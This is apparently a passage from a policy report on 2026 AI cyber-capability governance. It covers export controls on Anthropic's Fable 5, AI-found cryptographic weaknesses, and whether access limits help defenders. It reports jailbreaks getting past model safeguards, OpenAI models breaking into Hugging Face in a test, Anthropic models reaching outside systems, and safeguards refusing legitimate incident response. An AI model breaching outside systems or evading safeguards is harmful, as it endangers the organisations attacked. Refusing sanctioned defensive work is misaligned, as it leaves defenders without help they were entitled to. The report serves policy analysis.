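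The government's best legal argument is that the model's answer is itself the export. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The US control list includes technology for developing intrusion software, so an answer that teaches a foreign user to write an exploit could qualify. Providing that answer would fit the ordinary meaning of "release", because the user receives it.

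The argument would justify a much smaller restriction than the one Lutnick imposed. In his letter, he named the two models but did not identify particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone build. Most people used Fable for work unrelated to hacking, and its safeguards were supposed to block the dangerous answers. Even the explanation sent to Tarn's engineer might be exempt, since the rules let people discuss a flaw with those responsible for fixing it. To justify stopping every answer, officials would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

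### Why did the letter cover every foreigner?

Lutnick relied partly on a rule that lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The rule does not obviously apply to a nurse in Toronto or a French researcher at Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

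Officials did not explain this choice in the letter. They most likely feared diversion, since a Chinese officer could open an account as a Canadian business without the company ever knowing. Mayer Brown accepts that, given the models' reported abilities, the public record offers some basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use them, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A narrower letter could have covered users in the listed countries and required identity checks elsewhere. Anthropic could not have run those checks on a Friday evening, but it could have introduced them within weeks and restored service country by country.

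The letter's other legal basis was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they said the law requires. If it hadn't, that would be a simpler ground for striking down the letter than any argument about what a prompt does.

Anthropic might also have used an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. This is plausible according to the Harvard essay, but it assumes that Anthropic distributed the model to users, which is hard to reconcile with the company's better argument that users never receive it.

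### The case for acting first

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners serious hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and argue about the details later. If the suspension proves mistaken, the government can restore access in a day, but it can't retrieve an exploit that someone has already saved. Consultation takes months, and a dangerous technique could spread in that time.

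That is a good argument for an emergency power, but it applies equally to any model with a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic doubts that any model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon and was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that politics drove the decision, but it shows why an emergency power needs published criteria and a time limit. The letter had neither, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment.

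*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that Washington lacks both a trusted process for assessing such models and proportionate remedies. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also disliked the case-by-case approach and pressed the administration to write down a process. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. As a modest improvement, Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use an existing temporary category on its control list to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its models raised those concerns.

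### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the 2018 export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

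The company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the law firm that represented the company, says the case had raised broader questions about government authority. No judge ruled on those questions, so the department could send a similar letter under the same uncertain authority. A developer that receives one has little reason to sue if it expects to resolve the matter through negotiation within three weeks.

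Congress has considered giving the department clearer powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control remote access to items covered by export law. The House approved the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips through cloud services. The bill then went to the Senate banking committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still before Congress in late June, and FDD Action urged its passage in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

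The bill weakens the government's position on Fable, because the House is unlikely to have voted to grant a power it thought the department already had. If the bill became law, it would settle much of the argument about prompts, but officials would still have to decide which models are controlled items and who should be denied access to them.

### The weaknesses in encryption

AI models had also been getting better at cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November, the company published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two new US encryption standards. Companies and officials now faced a weakness that no software maker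 could patch, though experts said the attack fell far short of breaking the standards.

Two days later, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. It called these discoveries, combined with future quantum computers, "a significant threat", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. In a second statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. The two messages caused confusion, and some cryptographers suspected that the companies had found something they had not disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*.

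On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and are unrelated to the papers of 30 November. The companies are restricting access to the findings and keeping their methods secret.

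Other parts of the story rely on unnamed sources. The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) makes the broadest claims.

| Claim | Who says so | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | OpenAI and Anthropic, the NSA, and a named official at Britain's NCSC | Confirmed |
| They pose no immediate threat to the public | The same companies and agencies | Their judgement, which outsiders can't check without the details |
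| The NSA asked companies to pause the research | *The New York Times*, VandeHei | Not officially confirmed |
| Google also reported fast progress, though to a lesser extent | VandeHei | Unnamed sources |
| The administration has rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei | Unnamed sources, with no models or dates given |

The British official is Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, who called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The same report says the NSA wanted the companies to leave such research to small teams working closely with the agency. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, says the NSA did not immediately respond to questions. The companies' statement mentions no request, but it argues that slowing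 legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests that someone had asked them to slow down.

The claim about rejected models is harder to assess. It may partly refer to known events, since the government pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and limited the first release of GPT-5.6. If there were others, officials may have persuaded the developers informally or sent more "is informed" letters, which are confidential unless somebody reveals them. The June order would not have prevented this. It states only that its own section on frontier models creates no licensing power, and Lutnick's letter had already shown that officials could find such a power elsewhere.

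### An agency that breaks codes and protects them

The NSA breaks foreign codes and also sets cryptographic requirements for the systems that hold American secrets, so a weakness in common encryption could help it read foreign communications but also expose those secrets.

VandeHei offers a protective motive for the reported pause request, a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the companies' work. The NSA's public conduct fits that motive better than a wish to keep a valuable discovery to itself. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* describes the agency pressing operators of sensitive American systems to replace vulnerable encryption now, and the agency supported a wider public effort to do the same. If it had only wanted to exploit the weaknesses, it would have had good reason to keep quiet. Still, it can use whatever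 it has learned until its targets change their encryption too, and nobody has said publicly whether an equities board reviewed the findings.

The usual disclosure deadlines don't suit weaknesses in encryption methods. When someone reports the missing check in Tarn's gateway, Tarn can write a patch. A weakness in an encryption method affects every product that uses it, so the method has to be replaced everywhere. American and British authorities had set a target of early 2031 for the change. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Publishing the details after 90 days would expose nearly everyone, but if they stay secret, the owner of a hospital network has to plan an expensive replacement without seeing the evidence for it.

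The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Even a prompt switch to new encryption can't protect data that has already been copied, such as a medical file taken last year, so the companies have a strong reason to warn people early, even without details. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, an Associated Press report, quotes Whitehouse as saying that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so the change is well under way.

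### Rules in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has a statute, the AI Act, while the United States has a voluntary framework and an emergency letter. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" under the act if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025, which lists cyber offence as one of four risks they must always examine.

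The act lets the Commission demand information, test a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could have responded to Amazon's report by starting with questions and a formal dialogue, so Anthropic would have known the procedure and the possible penalties. This process would be slower, which is a disadvantage if a jailbreak is dangerous. The act doesn't govern what member states do for national security, so it would not settle whether an intelligence agency may exploit a weakness that a model finds.

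Britain has no equivalent statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to share and publishes some of the results, which gives outsiders more to examine than the classified American benchmark. In late November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and indicated that such principles should come before a British bill. In June, Britain and its closest intelligence partners had issued a public warning that told company boards to make sure their defences work during a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

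China regulates AI services more heavily than the others, but mostly to control content rather than to prevent hacking. Since 2023, companies have had to register public generative AI services that could influence public opinion and put them through a security assessment, which focuses largely on the model's output. The rules don't cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. Chinese developers also release many of their best models as open weights, and rules on services can't restrain someone who runs a downloaded copy abroad. However, China's 48-hour reporting rule for flaws in network products applies whether a person or a model found the flaw, which gives the government unusual control over what models discover.

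No international agreement links these systems. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. France and Canada signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States and China did not.

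### Reporting an ability before it spreads

A developer that discovers a dangerous new ability in its model usually knows about it weeks or months before anyone else. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed that developers and outside testers report such discoveries to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to the agencies that can prepare a defence, giving everyone else more time to respond. The process resembles coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, except that the developer often can't remove the ability with a patch.

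In the cryptography case, two companies found something dangerous, told the government and agreed on what to say, and the public got a warning before it got the details. This worked partly because both companies chose to report and had found a problem that the government also wanted fixed. A company that is about to release a profitable model may disclose less about what the model can do. An order from President Biden had required developers of the largest models to report their test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

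Whoever coordinates will learn of new ways to attack before almost anyone else. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the skill and staff to test the most capable models, which is a serious point in its favour. But a developer may hesitate to report to an agency that could use the discovery, and a foreign developer certainly will. CISA or the AI testing centre could instead receive the reports and call on the NSA's experts when needed. This arrangement would include a written rule on whether anyone may use a finding for intelligence before the people it endangers are warned.

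## Do limits on access protect defenders or hold them back?

When a developer stops the public from writing exploits with its model, it slows down both a gang that wants to break into Tarn's gateway and a hospital technician who wants to know whether the gateway is safe. Most people in this debate accept both effects but disagree about which is larger. That depends heavily on how soon the gang can get a similar model elsewhere.

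### Buying time

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company AISLE, who opposes limits on access, gives one of the clearest arguments for them. Baloo explains that a capable model puts years of knowledge into a tool almost anyone can use. State hackers already have that knowledge, so the concern is the much larger group of people who don't. Limits won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can make attacks harder and reduce the number of people able to turn a new technique into an attack quickly.

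Limits may also give defenders time to fix flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argue that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders this head start. Its partners found more than 10,000 flaws before a comparable open-weight model arrived about five months later.

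OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations made a similar appeal in an open letter in August 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they urged everyone to use the "defenders' window" and asked leading AI companies to give access, money and training to people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, so they would benefit commercially from limits on open-weight competitors.

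Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to work on cyber policy at the US Defense Department, agrees that defenders have a window but wants many more of them to use it. Writing for the Council during the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos, he argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* for wide access, even if some malicious users get it too. He would still restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop its companies from copying American models.

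### Who obeys the rules?

In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Cory Ondrejka argues that limits on access mostly restrict the defenders they are meant to help (Ondrejka, 2026). He says attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while American defenders have to go through procurement, compliance and audits. Ondrejka is a former US Navy officer and chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. He accepts that the danger is real and that an insider could misuse verified access, so he wants every approved user's actions logged.

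Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further by proposing to make cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI security at Meta, a publisher of open-weight models, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, since the developers can watch and block them. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it.

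Baloo is most worried about small organisations. A large bank that can't get a model can hire more people, but a small hospital may be unable to find or pay them. Small teams also maintain much of the software others use. Baloo has a commercial interest in wide access as AISLE's chief operating officer and head of security, but her concern fits how Anthropic chose Glasswing's first partners, a process that would probably have left out Tarn.

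Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that their security company, Hacktron, can plan around a model that openly refuses security work. They find hidden limits harder to deal with, because when a model quietly gets worse at a task, testers can't tell whether a clean result means the code is safe. Hacktron has tested open-weight models partly to reduce its dependence on closed ones.

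### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Some tasks suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and others needed a specialist with ten years' experience. For each open-weight model, AISI then found the closed model with about the same score and counted the months between their releases. It made a similar comparison on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with ten attempts per model.

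The table gives AISI's results from July 2026 and later measurements of GLM-5.3, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai launched in August.

| Test | Open-weight model | Result | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, the US testing centre | GLM-5.3 | Behind the leading US models | About 4 months |
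| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Level with the best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Full exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos | About 5 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The two newest estimates disagree about how much. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines many tests into an index, which puts GLM-5.3 level with models older than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's comparison uses one hard test, on which GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56 of 410, a difference small enough to be chance.

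GLM-5.3 may also be less skilled than its scores suggest. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular found the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test, though the scenarios weren't identical.

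The lag also depends on the kind of work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the Israeli company A Security reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, found 93% of the flaws planted in some web applications. It beat all five closed models in the test, none of them from Anthropic, at a fraction of the cost. But it scored 0% on Anthropic's internal test of taking control of a program, where GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos 6%. Open-weight models may therefore have caught up at finding common web flaws, while most remain well behind on well-protected software.

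A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) cites AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks closed models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model six months behind can reliably complete tasks only about 40% as long.

### How much can defenders fix in time?

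Suppose a restricted model finds a fixed set of flaws, defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, and a comparable open-weight model arrives after L months. Defenders will have fixed a share of 1 − (1/2)^(L/h) of the flaws by then.

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Fixed if the lag is 4 months | Fixed if the lag is 6 months | Fixed if the lag is 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
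| 2 months | 75% | 87.5% | 97% |
| 6 months | 37% | 50% | 69% |
| 12 months | 21% | 29% | 44% |

Only the ratio of the lag (L) to the repair time (h) matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the lag. A developer can't do much about how fast its competitors work, but it can pay people to write and test patches.

Real repairs have probably taken longer than most of the repair times assumed in this table. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If those reports had been open for three months on average, which is a guess, the repair time h would be about 16 months, and defenders would fix only 23% of the flaws in six months. Z.ai also has a backlog, having found 2,436 flaws in open-source projects, of which only 53 were public when it launched GLM-5.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its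 Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

The formula leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep introducing and stronger models keep finding. It also treats patching as even across organisations, but a rate of 87.5% could mean that every bank has patched and few hospitals have. Finally, it assumes that attackers have no comparable model until the open-weight one is released, but unauthorised people gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, and a hostile state may have its own model.

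Early access for attackers can reverse the result. The invented scenarios below show how, each starting with 100 flaws. They count one flaw-month for each month that a flaw remains unfixed while attackers have the model. If defenders fix half the remaining flaws every h months, the average flaw lasts h/ln 2 months, or about 1.44h.

| Access to the model | Time to fix half | When attackers get a comparable model | Flaw-months |
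|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 6 months | After 6 months | 433 |
| Open to everyone | 3 months | At once | 433 |
| Limited | 6 months | They had one all along | 866 |

If attackers have to wait six months, wide access has to halve the repair time just to break even. Limits would do better than the first row suggests, because defenders could use the open-weight model too once it arrived. If repairs then sped up to the three-month rate, the exposure would fall to 216 flaw-months. But if attackers had a comparable model all along, limits would just slow the repairs. Saxe's argument therefore depends on his claim that attackers already have powerful models.

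### Chinese models and copied answers

Z.ai recognised the risk in GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Vetted security partners took part in that evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks gives defenders little time, since even those who fix half their flaws every two months would fix only about 15% in that period.

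Fasano and colleagues found that, once GLM-5.3's weights were released, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Tom's Hardware found this less surprising than Anthropic did, because people already share versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed. It also notes that the full model takes an enormous amount of computing power to run. A small gang might have to rent that power, so the cost is still some obstacle.

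The White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not yet cover open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Even if it did, officials could not make a company in Beijing take part, or recall weights that people had already downloaded.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including David Sacks, suspect regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI, which has published an open-weight model itself, says that China's progress is not an argument against openness. Saxe worries that if American companies abandon the open-weight market, Chinese models will run commands on servers throughout the democratic world.

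Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week and hospitals can't. The evidence on patching supports Papadatos, but his point is also a reason to get help to hospitals sooner, whoever supplies the model.

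Another dispute concerns distillation, in which one company trains a model on another model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model. Kimi K3 did well on general tests, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading US models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this uneven performance. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable's answers would have been trained on few good examples of advanced hacking.

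If that is right, safeguards slow the spread of hacking abilities even to companies that copy a model. But the dates make it doubtful that Fable was the main source. Fable had been public for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, though a developer can add copied answers late in training. GLM-5.3 also shows that a company can build these abilities itself. Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model more training, and the reported ExploitBench score rose from 24% to 54%.

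US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Supporters of open-weight models fear that a crackdown would also affect models developed independently, since outsiders can't easily tell which answers a model learned from. It would hurt researchers too, who can study and modify open-weight models more freely than closed ones.

### The Hugging Face investigation

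In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intruder in part of its systems. The intruder was an AI agent that had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted to use a model to work out what had happened, which meant giving it the attacker's real commands and code.

The commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and worked out the timeline, which credentials were stolen and the real damage in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data and the credentials from leaving the company.

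Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, before it knew which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models had broken in during a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for that test, so the limits that blocked the investigators did not apply to the models that broke in.

The episode shows that safeguards can block urgent, legitimate work at a company with skilled staff, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. Ondrejka treats it as proof that the current rules fail defenders, but one case can't show how often this happens or how many attackers the same safeguards block. Hugging Face doesn't say whether it had applied for either company's trusted-access scheme. If it hadn't, the case is better evidence for emergency approval than for removing the safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument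 against safety measures on hosted models".

The investigators also managed without a frontier model. They used GLM-5.2, which was four to seven months behind the best closed models on AISI's tests but could still read the logs. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. A large company can do that, but a hospital without the computers or staff would still depend on a hosted model, so it would need to get approval to use one before an attack.

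### What real attacks show

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-documented AI-run campaign, which is suspected to be Chinese. The hackers used Claude, a closed model, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The campaign counts against Saxe's view that attackers will avoid models whose developers are watching, but it supports his case for monitoring, because Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the accounts.

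Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also describes a reported campaign from August 2026, in which suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks, but the report is still worth taking seriously.

Saxe argues that the crisis predicted by supporters of limits should already have arrived. He cites reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's NCSC that AI has mostly helped attackers with familiar tasks, especially deception and researching targets. He wrote this on 1 July, before the Hugging Face intrusion and the August campaign. VulnCheck later found that attackers exploit AI-discovered flaws at about the usual rate, which fits his view, though the finding covers only published flaws.

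These records probably leave out a lot, because they can't cover what people do with downloaded weights. Victims also miss some intrusions. Ondrejka reports that after the Hugging Face case, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three in which its models had reached outside systems, and that two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can see what would have happened in the same months without limits. Attacks might stay flat because the limits work or because they were never needed, and a rise could mean that the limits are failing or that it would have been steeper without them. Comparing companies with and without early access doesn't solve this, because the limits are also supposed to protect companies without early access.

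GLM-5.3 offers a partial test of whether limits on access protect defenders. If open weights give attackers new abilities, attacks after August 2026 should increase most on the kinds of flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit and earlier open-weight models couldn't. A clear increase there would support limits, especially if investigators recovered logs of the model's activity. Evidence that, before the weights came out, defenders had fixed most of the flaws found through Glasswing would also support limits. The case for wide access would be stronger if attacks didn't increase, or if criminals turned out to have been using comparable models since the spring.

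How much the limits hold defenders back is easier to measure. Ondrejka suggests recording how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool, how often models refuse approved work, how long it takes to assess a live incident, and how often defenders fall back on foreign models for sensitive tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the first two figures from their own records. If a small hospital waited months for approval while a bank waited days, the figures would support Baloo's objection.
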